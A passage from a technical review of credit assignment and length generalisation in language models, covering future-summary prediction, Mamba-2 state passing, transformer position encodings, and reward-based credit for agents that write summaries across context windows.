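In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token and a summary of the whole future text, instead of several individual future tokens. In the simple version, the model predicts which tokens will appear in the coming stretch of text, but not their order. In the learned version, a second language model reads the text from right to left, and the main model predicts its hidden state. This hidden state should leave out details of the future text that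 don't affect the next token.

On graphs with two paths of length 6 or 8, the simple summary gave perfect accuracy. Next-token and multi-token training both generalised poorly. Even with four extra output layers, multi-token prediction couldn't solve the longer graphs.

Mahajan and colleagues then trained language models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved, with up to 16 attempts at each mathematics and coding problem. Multi-token prediction here means predicting one extra token.

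| Benchmark | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Multi-token prediction helped with code and science questions but hurt mathematics. The learned summary did better than next-token training on everything except GSM8K, although its lead on MATH was within the margin of error. Training with the summary took about twice the computation because the right-to-left model was as large as the main one. The comparison held the amount of text fixed, so it doesn't show whether next-token training would have caught up with twice the computation.

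Training on more distant targets can lower performance. When the extra output layer had to predict a token picked at random from the next 32, the score on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 37.9%. Most distant tokens are unpredictable, so they add noise to the training signal. Extending the simple summary from 12 tokens to 100 improved GSM8K slightly but lowered ARC-Easy from 73.7% to 66.2%.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent lookahead, which also changes how the model generates text. At selected positions, the model feeds its hidden state back into its input several times before choosing a token. Training compares the resulting hidden predictions with the true tokens that follow. The predictions can attend to one another in both directions, so an expected later token can change the choice of the next one. Noci and colleagues report that this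 substantially outperformed ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, a set of logic questions. The method gives the model both extra computation for difficult tokens and a longer training target, and either could help with such puzzles.

### Short-sighted or slow to learn?

These gains could mean that next-token training favours short-sighted solutions, or only that it takes longer to find far-sighted ones. In principle, the objective favours foresight. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce everything in the text, including the results of its author's planning. On new graphs with two paths, a model that guesses the first step has an average loss of at least 0.69 on that step, while a model that traces the path backwards has a loss of zero. For learned optimisers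 tuned on short runs, by contrast, the greedy schedule is the best one for the objective.

But an objective can favour a solution that training never finds. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to see whether the ability would emerge late, but it didn't. They argue that unlimited data wouldn't remove the shortcut either. In practice, then, next-token training on these graphs produced short-sighted models.

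Another task from Mahajan and colleagues had the opposite result. Each sequence listed several sibling nodes and then their parent, so foreseeing the parent made the siblings easier to predict. Next-token training eventually produced perfectly coherent sequences, as did every other method. Training with the learned summary only reached that point sooner.

The language benchmarks don't show which case is more typical. If next-token training were only slow, its disadvantage might be expected to shrink with more training. From models with 3 billion weights to models with 8 billion trained on four times as much text, the learned summary's lead grew from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points on ARC-Easy and from 0.4 to 6.3 on HumanEval+, but on GSM8K a 2.6-point lead became a 1.1-point deficit. This trend is hard to interpret because model size and the amount of text changed together, and the smaller models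 scored close to chance on the science questions. Longer runs at a single size, with equal computation for each method, would be more informative.

Whichever explanation is right, all three methods take their targets from existing text. They can teach a model to predict more of that text in advance, but its predictions don't affect what comes next, so the training is still consequence-blind.

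## Modern models trained on segments of long sequences

A loss can train the computation at an earlier position only if both fall within the same training example. Developers split text into pieces of a fixed length, called the training context, and normally no gradient passes from one piece to the next. If a model's training context is 8,000 tokens, no loss has corrected a computation more than 8,000 tokens before it. Most training runs also start each piece with an empty memory, so neither gradient nor information passes between pieces, much like between episodes in reinforcement learning.

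Users often give a trained model inputs much longer than its training sequences. Maintaining performance on such inputs is called length generalisation. It would be impossible if the naive claim were right, and many models do fail soon after the input exceeds their training context. But experiments suggest that limiting gradients to short segments is not the main cause. Long inputs produce internal states that did not occur in training, and briefly exposing the model to those states can often fix the failure.

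### Cached segments in Transformer-XL

Transformer-XL, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2019, read a text one segment at a time and passed information forward between segments, but did not pass gradients back. It reused the hidden activations of the previous segment (Haq, 2026, *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*). At each layer, a position could attend to the previous segment's stored hidden states from the layer below. Those states had drawn on the segment before that, so each layer let information travel one segment further. With 12 layers and segments of 512 tokens, information could travel about 6,000 tokens.

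This blocks gradients only at segment boundaries. A loss in one segment can't train the model's computation in the previous segment to prepare for it, though it can train the weights that turn the cached hidden states into keys and values. Within a segment, later losses still train the computation at earlier positions. The model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature for use 300 tokens later, that feature will also be in the cache when the next segment begins. The cutoff therefore matters most for features that are useful only at distances longer than a segment.

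### Mamba-2 past 2,048 tokens

State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear attention models, are today's recurrent networks. They compress the past into a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does, but each new state is a linear function of the previous one, which makes training easier to run in parallel. One layer computes

*h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t*  and  *y_t = C_tᵀ·h_t*

Here *A_t* controls how much of the old state remains, *B_t* how the input enters the state, and *C_t* how the layer computes its output from the state. Nothing in these equations depends on the length of the text, so such a model could in principle process text of any length.

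In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Ricardo Buitrago Ruiz and Albert Gu tested the published Mamba-2 models, which were trained with a context of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, perplexity rose until the models were virtually useless. Mamba-1 failed in the same way, as did a gated linear attention model trained with a context of 512 tokens.

The failure depended on training as well as architecture. Models trained with longer contexts handled long inputs better, and larger models needed longer training contexts to do so. The amount of training also mattered. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million weights and a training context of 1,024 tokens handled long inputs well until it had trained on more than 7.5 times as much text as recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard rule for matching data to model size. The model had evidently lost an ability,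 which is hard to explain by a gradient cutoff that stayed in the same place throughout training.

### Too much influence from distant tokens

One might guess that Mamba-2 fails because it forgets everything more than 2,048 tokens back. That alone would do little harm, since a model that used only the most recent 2,048 tokens would predict about as well at position 8,000 as at position 2,000. To see what the models were doing instead, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu devised a measure called effective remembrance:

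*EffRem_T(t) = d( q(· | x_0 … x_T), q(· | x_t … x_T) )*

The function *q* gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The measure compares these probabilities when the model is given the whole text and when the first *t* tokens are missing. The distance *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 with the whole text, but 0.3 and 0.7 with the shortened text, the distance is 0.6.

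For ordinary text, removing a few hundred tokens from the beginning should hardly affect a prediction 8,000 tokens later, but it changed Mamba-2's prediction drastically. Even with the most recent 4,096 tokens left in place, removing the earlier half of the text produced a distance close to 1 between the predictions with and without it. The distant past had too much influence on these models, the opposite of what the naive claim predicts.

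Effective remembrance measures whether early tokens affect the output, so a high value doesn't show that the model uses them sensibly. A model whose state is badly wrong may react to any input. In an online summary of their work, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that the model came to depend too much on the first few tokens because training always started from a state of zero, and it learned to use those tokens to move its state away from zero quickly.

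### The unexplored states hypothesis

Their broader explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis, is that a recurrent model fails on long sequences if its training covered only some of the states it would reach by running indefinitely. With enough training, it overfits to the states it reached in training and performs poorly in the others.

The equations above make this easier to picture. Suppose a layer has already read 6,000 tokens and now reads 2,000 more. Its state is what it would have been after reading only the last 2,000, plus a leftover from the first 6,000:

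*h_t = (state from the last 2,000 tokens alone) + A_t·A_{t−1}· … ·A_s·h_{s−1}*

where *s* is the first of the 2,000 new steps. (This holds exactly for one layer with its inputs fixed. In a deep model, the leftover also changes the inputs to the layers above.) In ordinary training the leftover is always zero at the start of a segment, so the model gets no practice at working with the leftover from a long text.

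Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that in the Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, mainly because of a few parts of certain layers. Large values weren't the problem in themselves, though. After a short course of training repaired the model, the state was larger than before at nearly every position, but it no longer changed much as the text went on.

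### Four starting states

If unfamiliar states are the cause, a model should recover once it is trained on them, even in short segments. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the published Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of their original training, and replaced the usual zero state at the start of a segment with one of four alternatives.

| Starting state | How the researchers obtained it | Effect on long inputs |
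|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The same spread of values throughout the state | Slight improvement in the model with 370 million weights, failure in the two larger ones |
| Fitted noise | Mean and spread matched to real final states, separately for each part of the state | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million weights, failure at 1.3 billion |
| State passing | The final state from an unrelated text | Stable to 32,000 tokens in all three models |
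| Truncated BPTT | The final state from the preceding part of the same text | Stable to 32,000 tokens in all three models |

The models did better when their starting states were closer to real ones. Fitted noise probably failed in the largest model because its numbers are independent of one another, unlike those in a real state. With state passing, 500 steps were enough for stable predictions up to 128,000 tokens.

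State passing separates exposure from credit more cleanly than truncated BPTT does. Both methods stop the gradient at the start of the segment, but the initial state in state passing comes from a different text rather than the preceding one, so it contains nothing that could help with the predictions. The two methods nevertheless worked about equally well. To predict stably on long texts, the models had to be trained starting from the states that long texts produce, but this did not require gradients that reached further back or longer training texts.

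The same lesson came from the LSTMs that labelled speech badly in continuous use until their training covered a wider range of states.

### Stable predictions and distant facts

State passing might work by teaching a model to ignore the initial state it inherits. That state is useless in training, and the distant past had less influence on the models' predictions afterwards. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call stable performance on long inputs "length robustness" and distinguish it from the ability to use information from beyond the training context. They tested for that ability with three tasks.

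The BABILong benchmark hides the facts needed to answer a question inside a long text. The Mamba-2 model with 780 million weights did much better after state passing or truncated BPTT, and its performance remained reasonable up to 256,000 tokens. This held whether the model saw a few examples in its prompt or first trained on the task in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

In the passkey task, the model has to recall a five-digit number hidden in a long stretch of filler. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained models on this task for 1,000 steps, again with sequences of 2,048 tokens. They used fitted noise as the starting state because a real final state would come from just after the model had given the number, which would be misleading at the start of a new problem. The 780-million-weight model recalled the number perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, about 125 times the training length. The filler repeated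 the same few sentences, such as "The grass is green", so the number was the only thing worth storing. The result shows that a state can hold a fact for a very long time, but not that it can pick out and keep many facts from ordinary prose.

Copying requires more from the state because every token matters. A model with 45 million weights was trained from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested on copying sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of characters it copied correctly from 27% to 47%.

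### What exposure can't teach

These models learned to store information during pretraining, not during the extra steps. Pretraining used full gradients within 2,048 tokens, and ordinary text contains many reasons to remember something for ten, a hundred or a thousand tokens. The passkey training also placed the number at varying distances from the question. State passing and fitted noise let the models keep using this ability when their states would otherwise have become unfamiliar.

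Suppose a text contains a code word that is needed only 5,000 tokens later. With segments of 2,048 tokens, no gradient connects the code word to its use. State passing would start the final segment with a state from another text, which contains the wrong code word or none. Truncated BPTT would start it with the state from the same text, so the model could at least learn to use any trace of the code word in that state, as in the corridor. The two methods worked equally well for predicting ordinary text, but they might differ greatly here.

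The experiments in *The RNN Homunculus* (van Gemert, 2026) are consistent with this. LSTMs and similar networks learn gates that control what they keep in memory, but they must learn those gates from the same fading gradients. In controlled classification tasks, the networks struggled when every training example required a long memory. Adding examples with short dependencies let them solve the long ones too, and what they learned extended to different class labels. They then matched or beat newer architectures, including Mamba. The obstacle was vanishing gradients rather than a cutoff, but short examples helped for the same reason they would in the corridor.

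A network that has learned to store facts may not keep them for longer than its training required. Haq attached a state of 64 numbers to GPT-2 and kept GPT-2's weights frozen. The system had to work out a hidden code from a series of clues that each ruled out some candidates. It had access to earlier clues only through the state. With 16 candidates and 4 to 16 clues, it came within 4.4 percentage points of a model with access to every clue. With 32 candidates, it was 20.9 points behind. When a series was longer than those in training, the state lost clues that had appeared only once.

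Capacity is another limit that exposure doesn't remove. Schmidhuber (2026), in *History Replays Itself*, reports that Gated DeltaNet, a recent linear attention model, averaged only 1.7% on six retrieval tasks at a length of one million tokens. NoteBank, an external store that saves selected passages and feeds the relevant ones back through the model, raised this to 70.3%. Since NoteBank involves no training, the improvement can't have come from better credit assignment. The model could use the evidence when it was fed back but hadn't kept it in its state. *To Infinity and Beyond* proves a related limit for state-space models, which cannot by themselves accurately solve any problem that requires "truly long-form" output, as the paper formally defines it. With suitable external tools and matching training data, they can learn to solve such problems at any length.

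### Whether credit must pass through the state

Jiang (2026) argues that the credit reaching earlier states does matter, and rescales the gradient during the backward pass. This need not contradict the Mamba-2 results, because a model may need good credit to learn what to store, but only exposure to keep using that skill on longer texts. Rescaling can strengthen a signal that has faded, but it can't restore one that a cutoff has removed.

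*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in training a language model without any backpropagation through time (BPTT). The model keeps its memory in connections between artificial neurons that change as it reads. Without BPTT, it still learned a fair amount of English, with a loss of 0.75 to 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for a model trained with BPTT. But it lost the ability to match concepts between languages when translating. The comparison of losses is loose, because the 0.65 came from a model trained only on English and the other figures came from translation. The design also hadn't been adapted to training without BPTT. Still, the failure to match concepts is what one would expect if errors in the translation no longer corrected how the model processed the earlier words it needed.

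Kumar and Isola (2026) train a recurrent network to reproduce a transformer's summaries of the past. They first train the transformer to produce a summary at each step that supports good predictions of the future. The recurrent network then learns to predict the next summary from the current one and the next input, which is an ordinary one-step prediction problem. This shows that a recurrent network can learn what to remember without any gradient through time. Credit still reaches the past through the transformer, which determines what is worth remembering, much as the reconstruction loss of Trinh and colleagues did for LSTMs.

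In some recurrent computations, the earlier steps hardly matter. A looped language model passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before predicting a token, so the recurrence is over passes through the layers rather than positions in the text. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trains such models, with up to 1.6 billion weights, so that the state settles towards a fixed point. The closer the state gets to that point, the less the earlier steps affect the result, which allows truncated backpropagation through the loops. Schiller and Müller's bound relies on a similar kind of forgetting, which cannot happen in a network that keeps a lasting memory of a cue.

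### Training transformers segment by segment

Researchers are again limiting gradients between segments, this time in large transformers, to process long texts with less memory. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) does this with 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 whose context windows other researchers had already extended to 32,000 or 80,000 tokens.

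The model reads one segment at a time. Its local attention heads can attend to the current segment and to a fixed number of keys and values from the end of the previous one. In four of the layers, long-range heads can also look up keys and values from anywhere earlier in the text. The training gradient passes through the local heads into the preceding segment but no further, and it doesn't reach the old keys and values that the long-range heads retrieve.

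For example, the loss on segment 3 can correct how the model processed segment 2, but not how it processed segment 1. The researchers also tried running the gradient back one more segment. In a third condition, the model trained with ordinary full attention but had to process text in segments when tested. The table gives scores on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks.

| Task | Gradient reaches one earlier segment | Gradient reaches two | Trained with full attention, tested in segments |
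|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 7.58 | 8.88 | 3.52 |
| Questions about several documents | 8.56 | 8.48 | 2.79 |
| Summarising | 8.70 | 9.36 | 6.80 |
| Learning from examples | 63.76 | 64.42 | 36.97 |
| Synthetic tasks | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Code | 56.02 | 52.71 | 21.37 |
| Average | 24.17 | 24.07 | 11.91 |

The researchers conclude that a longer gradient doesn't help. The averages support that, but the longer gradient did slightly better on four of the six tasks, and its lower average is due almost entirely to code. Without repeated runs, it's hard to say whether any of these small differences are real.

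The difference between training in segments and training with full attention is much larger, and it comes from the forward pass, because the third model had never been trained with a restricted view of the past. This agrees with the Mamba-2 experiments, where training under the right conditions also mattered more than how far back the gradient reached. The result has the same limitation as those experiments, since LLaMA 2 had learned to use context before its training in segments began.

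That may be why a similar cutoff did more harm in *Memo*, the agent that searched simulated homes. *Memo* had to learn from scratch what to put in its summaries, and gradients from later segments were the most direct training signal for that. The LLaMA models, by contrast, stored keys and values that they had already learned to produce.

The paper also proves that truncated BPTT computes the exact gradient of its training objective. The result is correct, but the objective treats everything before the cutoff as fixed, so the proof doesn't show that the missing terms are unimportant.

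### How far transformers now reach

Transformers can also encounter unfamiliar conditions beyond their training context, most commonly involving position. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, with some components turning quickly and others slowly. A component that turns by 0.0001 radians per token covers relative angles of up to about 0.8 radians in a training context of 8,192 tokens. At twice that length, it reaches about 1.6 radians, which is outside the range the model was trained on.

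Hu, Hu and colleagues measured the effect in November 2026 in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained models with 345 million weights on contexts of 8,192 tokens and tested them on contexts of up to 512,000. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tasks: finding one stated fact, finding a fact among similar ones, and following a chain of variable assignments.

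| Length of input | Full attention, RoPE | The same with YaRN | Full attention, HoPE | HiLS, HoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 / 99 / 42 | 100 / 99 / 42 | 100 / 99 / 54 | 100 / 91 / 73 |
| 16K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 93 / 21 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 100 / 85 / 65 |
| 32K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 84 / 6 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 100 / 89 / 67 |
| 128K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 39 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 88 / 69 |
| 512K | – | – | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 91 / 52 |

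The standard design failed completely at twice its training length. YaRN, which slows some of the rotations and sharpens attention, restored much of the lost ability without any training, so the model already had the skill of retrieving distant facts. HoPE keeps only the fast rotations, whose angles all occurred in training. HiLS divides the past into blocks and selects a limited number of them for each query. Combined with HoPE, HiLS could still find a single fact at more than 60 times its training length, although no gradient had spanned more than 8,192 tokens in training.

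Familiar positions weren't enough for full attention to work well on longer text. As the text gets longer, the same total attention is split among more keys, so the relevant one gets a smaller share. Selecting a fixed number of blocks limits this dilution, but the model also has to select the right ones. Hu and colleagues tested another block-selecting design that kept its attention almost as concentrated as HiLS did, but it increasingly failed to rank the block with the answer first.

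Like Mamba-2, transformers can overfit to their training length. Hu and colleagues trained a version of HiLS with no position encoding. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. A token's absolute position also became easier to read from the model's hidden states, which suggests that the model was learning behavior specific to the first 8,192 positions.

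Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that long training hurts length generalisation in ordinary transformers too, and that weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting, makes the problem worse. Dropout, which randomly sets some values inside the network to zero during training, helped when applied at the right point. They limited some layers of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, to a 4,000-token window and continued its training with dropout on 4,000-token contexts. The model could then retrieve a hidden fact perfectly from contexts 64 times as long. Dropout also extended the useful range of Mamba-2 at least fourfold. Dropout helps without exposing a model to the states that long texts produce, so such exposure isn't the only remedy, although dropout may work partly by making the model tolerate a wider range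 of states.

The longest reported reach is far greater, at 32 million tokens. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained models on contexts of 4,000 tokens, and these models generalised to that length on BABILong and on RULER, the benchmark from which Hu and colleagues took their tasks.

Developers of general-purpose models still mostly rely on further training with long texts. *EngGPT2* (2026) compares a model whose positions had only been stretched with YaRN to the same model after additional long-context training. On inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, the first got sharply worse as length increased, while the second stayed substantially more accurate, though its developers still considered its performance limited. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that small full-attention transformers deteriorated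 sharply past their training length, and that the decline came later for one trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens than for one trained on sequences of 32,000.

Models also extend to longer sequences more easily when they look up a fact than when they carry out a calculation. Even HiLS with HoPE fell from 73% to 52% on chains of variable assignments. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, tracking five coloured balls through a series of swaps. They trained looped transformers, which repeated their layers once per swap, on 2 to 10 swaps. The best of these got all five balls right in 99.4% of tests with 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% of tests with 20 to 40. A larger transformer with a fixed number of layers scored 38.1% and 0%. Beyond 40 swaps, even the best looped models were close to guessing.

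## Credit over long tasks when language model agents are trained by reward

A reward can correct an action from a context window the agent cleared long ago, even though no gradient can pass between the windows. The agent's words also affect what it reads next, so training by reward isn't consequence-blind in the way pretraining is.

### One score for the whole attempt

Suppose an agent attempts a task by taking actions *a_1* to *a_T*, and let *s_t* be the contents of its context before action *a_t*. The policy gradient is

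*∇J = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]*

where *J* is the expected reward and *π(a_t | s_t)* is the probability the model gives to the action. The advantage *A_t* estimates how much better the action was than the model's usual behaviour, and its sign determines whether training makes the action more or less probable.

PPO estimates advantages with a critic, a second network that predicts the return. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt *i*, with reward *R_i*, gets the advantage

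*A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

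GRPO therefore sets no credit horizon within an attempt. In the version of the corridor where the agent must first make a detour to see the cue, GRPO would give the detour as much credit for a win as it gives the final turn.

Giving every action in an attempt the same credit adds noise, because irrelevant actions get credit too. Suppose each turn offers two options that the agent picks equally often, and only the choice at turn 3 matters. One option at that turn leads to success 40% of the time and the other 10%, so their average advantages are about +0.35 and −0.35. At every other turn, both options average zero, but each still gets 1.73 when an attempt succeeds and −0.58 when it fails. If the choices are independent, the useful correction at turn 3 becomes larger than the combined random corrections at the other turns after about 33 attempts in a 5-turn task, 410 in a 50-turn task, and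 4,200 in a 500-turn task.

Real tasks are already long enough for this to matter. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up in which attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of one bad command at turn 3, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible actions that follow as much as the bad command.

### Notes that outlast the context window

When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the agent can write a summary, clear the window and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. The summaries in *Memo* were vectors, so gradients could run back through them. A written summary consists of sampled words, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the sampling. Policy gradient training still works because writing the summary is an action. It can change the probability of the summary, given the window in which the agent wrote it, according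 to a reward that arrives several windows later.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can leave itself a note before its window clears. It writes down the cue half the time, always follows the note if there is one, and guesses otherwise. It wins every attempt with a note and half of those without, or 75% overall. Writing the note has an average advantage of about +0.58 and not writing it about −0.58, so training quickly reinforces writing the note. If the agent ignored its notes, both figures would be zero. A pretrained language model can already use a note, unlike a recurrent network that starts from random weights.

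*ReSum* (2025) describes an early version for search agents. It splits each attempt into segments at each summary, and all the segments share one reward for the final answer. SUPO, another 2025 method, also gives the shared advantage to the summaries.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much that credit helps. They trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on software tasks, with windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens respectively and up to three summaries per attempt. The table gives the percentage solved of 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the models could use summaries during the test.

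| Reinforcement learning | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Within one window | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Across summaries, no credit for summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Across summaries, with credit for them | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the improvement came from training the model to continue from a summary, much as Mamba-2 had to be trained on unfamiliar states. Crediting the summaries added less than 2 points, which could be chance, since standard deviations between evaluation runs reached 2.8 points. On Terminal-Bench, this training alone barely improved scores, and crediting the summaries added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air. In the Air runs, summaries grew longer and more detailed over training when they were credited, and shorter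 otherwise.

Ending every segment with a copy of the final reward wasn't the best arrangement. It makes an early summary appear to have come just before the outcome, so Li and colleagues multiply the advantages in each segment by *(γλ)^N*, where *N* is the number of tokens the agent generates in later segments. They set γ to 1, so there is no ordinary discounting. λ is a PPO setting that controls how much weight later events get in an advantage. They set it to 1 − 1/(1.5·*l*), where *l* is the response length, so the multiplier falls to about 0.37 when *N* reaches 1.5 times *l*.

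This correction is a soft credit horizon across summaries. Without it, Air's scores fell from 66.4% to 63.0% on SWE-bench and from 26.2% to 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. It is only an approximation, because the exact calculation would carry value errors back from each segment to the one before, which would prevent the system from processing the segments in parallel. The method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights.

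### A separate signal for each summary

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) argues that the final reward is too noisy a guide to the quality of one summary. Its method compares how the agent acts after reading the summary with how it would have acted with the history that the summary replaced. It does this by calculating the probability of each token in the agent's later actions in both contexts. A summary earns more reward when the two sets of probabilities are closer. A second signal trains the later actions to be more like those the agent would take with the full history.

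They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, with a 32,000-token window. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents.

| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Plus a reward for each summary | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Plus correction of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
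| Plus both | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Final reward only, one window of 128,000 tokens | 63.8% | 55.5% |

Rewarding the summaries directly helped little by itself, so noisy credit for summaries can't have been the whole problem. The agent also had to learn to act well on the information in them.

The new signal itself has a short horizon, because the comparison stops at the next summary. If the agent doesn't need a detail until two windows later, only the final reward can credit the summary for keeping it. The comparison also uses the agent's own behaviour with the full history as its standard, so a summary gets no extra credit for leading to better decisions than the full history would have.

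The agent trained in a single 128,000-token window got considerably worse when Jiang and colleagues tested it with shorter windows and summaries. The *RECAP* agent still scored 60% to 63% on BrowseComp-Plus with windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, even though the shortest window required more summaries than the agent had used in training. Total length stayed at 128,000 tokens, so the test varied the number of breaks but not the length of the task.

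### When one reward leads to repetition

Training on a single final reward can make an agent's behaviour repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion weights on three small games: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. A model with 3 billion weights learned to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. Episodes lasted up to five turns, with no discounting.

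On the gambling task, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names suggested. Later it repeated fixed phrases and made the same choice every time. Wang and colleagues call this collapse the "Echo Trap" and think training amplified whatever template happened to earn reward. The collapse is hard to escape because, once the attempts in a group are nearly identical, their rewards differ mainly by luck and the advantages contain little information.

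The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at update 40, and average reward collapsed at update 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that game.

The model's written reasoning also shrank, from 307 to 90 tokens per response in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was sparse, delayed reward, which can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. They found incoherent reasoning that still earned high rewards.

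The delay can't be the whole explanation. The model also collapsed on the gambling task, which has only one turn, and its reasoning there shrank from 66 tokens to 18. On WebShop, which has several turns, performance improved without collapsing. The Echo Trap is therefore better evidence that final rewards carry little information about how an agent reached its answer than that agents neglect distant consequences.

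### Giving each step its own credit

Many recent methods reduce the noise by giving some steps more credit than others. GiGPO, which later work often uses as a baseline, finds steps in different attempts where the agent received the same observation and compares the returns that followed.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model's own hindsight. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful ending to the prompt and measures how probable each earlier action now looks. Dividing this by the average over the attempt gives a ratio *ρ_t*, and the hindsight value of the action is

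*Q_t = ρ_t · γ^(T−t) · R*

An action twice as likely as the average gets twice the credit, up to a limit. HCAPO standardises these values across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which mixes the advantage for the whole episode with GiGPO's advantage for the step. The step advantage gets 75% of the weight when a response is about as surprising as the model's average response in that attempt, and its weight rises to 100% when the response is twice as surprising. The idea is that surprising responses tend to mark real decisions.

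*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines step credit with compaction. The agent cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence in its summaries, and training compares these citations across attempts at the same question. A turn gets extra credit if several successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do. It can get a larger penalty if only failed attempts cite it, and it gets no adjustment if both kinds do.

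The table compares each method with credit for the whole episode. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Episode credit | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 87.0% |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | WebShop | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 73.8% |
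| GACA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | ALFWorld | 85.9% | 96.9% |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3 8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 32.1% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3 32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.9% | 47.0% |

The gains are large, but the episode-credit baselines differ between papers. The first and fifth rows use the same model and benchmark, yet episode credit scores 13 points higher in the GACA experiments. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from an earlier paper, whereas the GACA researchers ran their own control, with up to 300 updates and the best checkpoint selected. Differences in training and evaluation can therefore matter about as much as the credit method. HCAPO was also almost level with GiGPO, which scored 86.7% and 90.8% on ALFWorld.

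The controls for GACA are more informative because only the credit changed. Step credit alone scored 84.6%, slightly below episode credit alone, while an equal mixture scored 93.1%. Using surprise scores to vary the mixture from step to step raised this to 96.9%, but randomly reassigning those scores among the steps of each attempt lowered it to 88.5%. The two kinds of credit evidently have different errors, and performance depends on which steps get more of each kind. Each result comes from a single training run.

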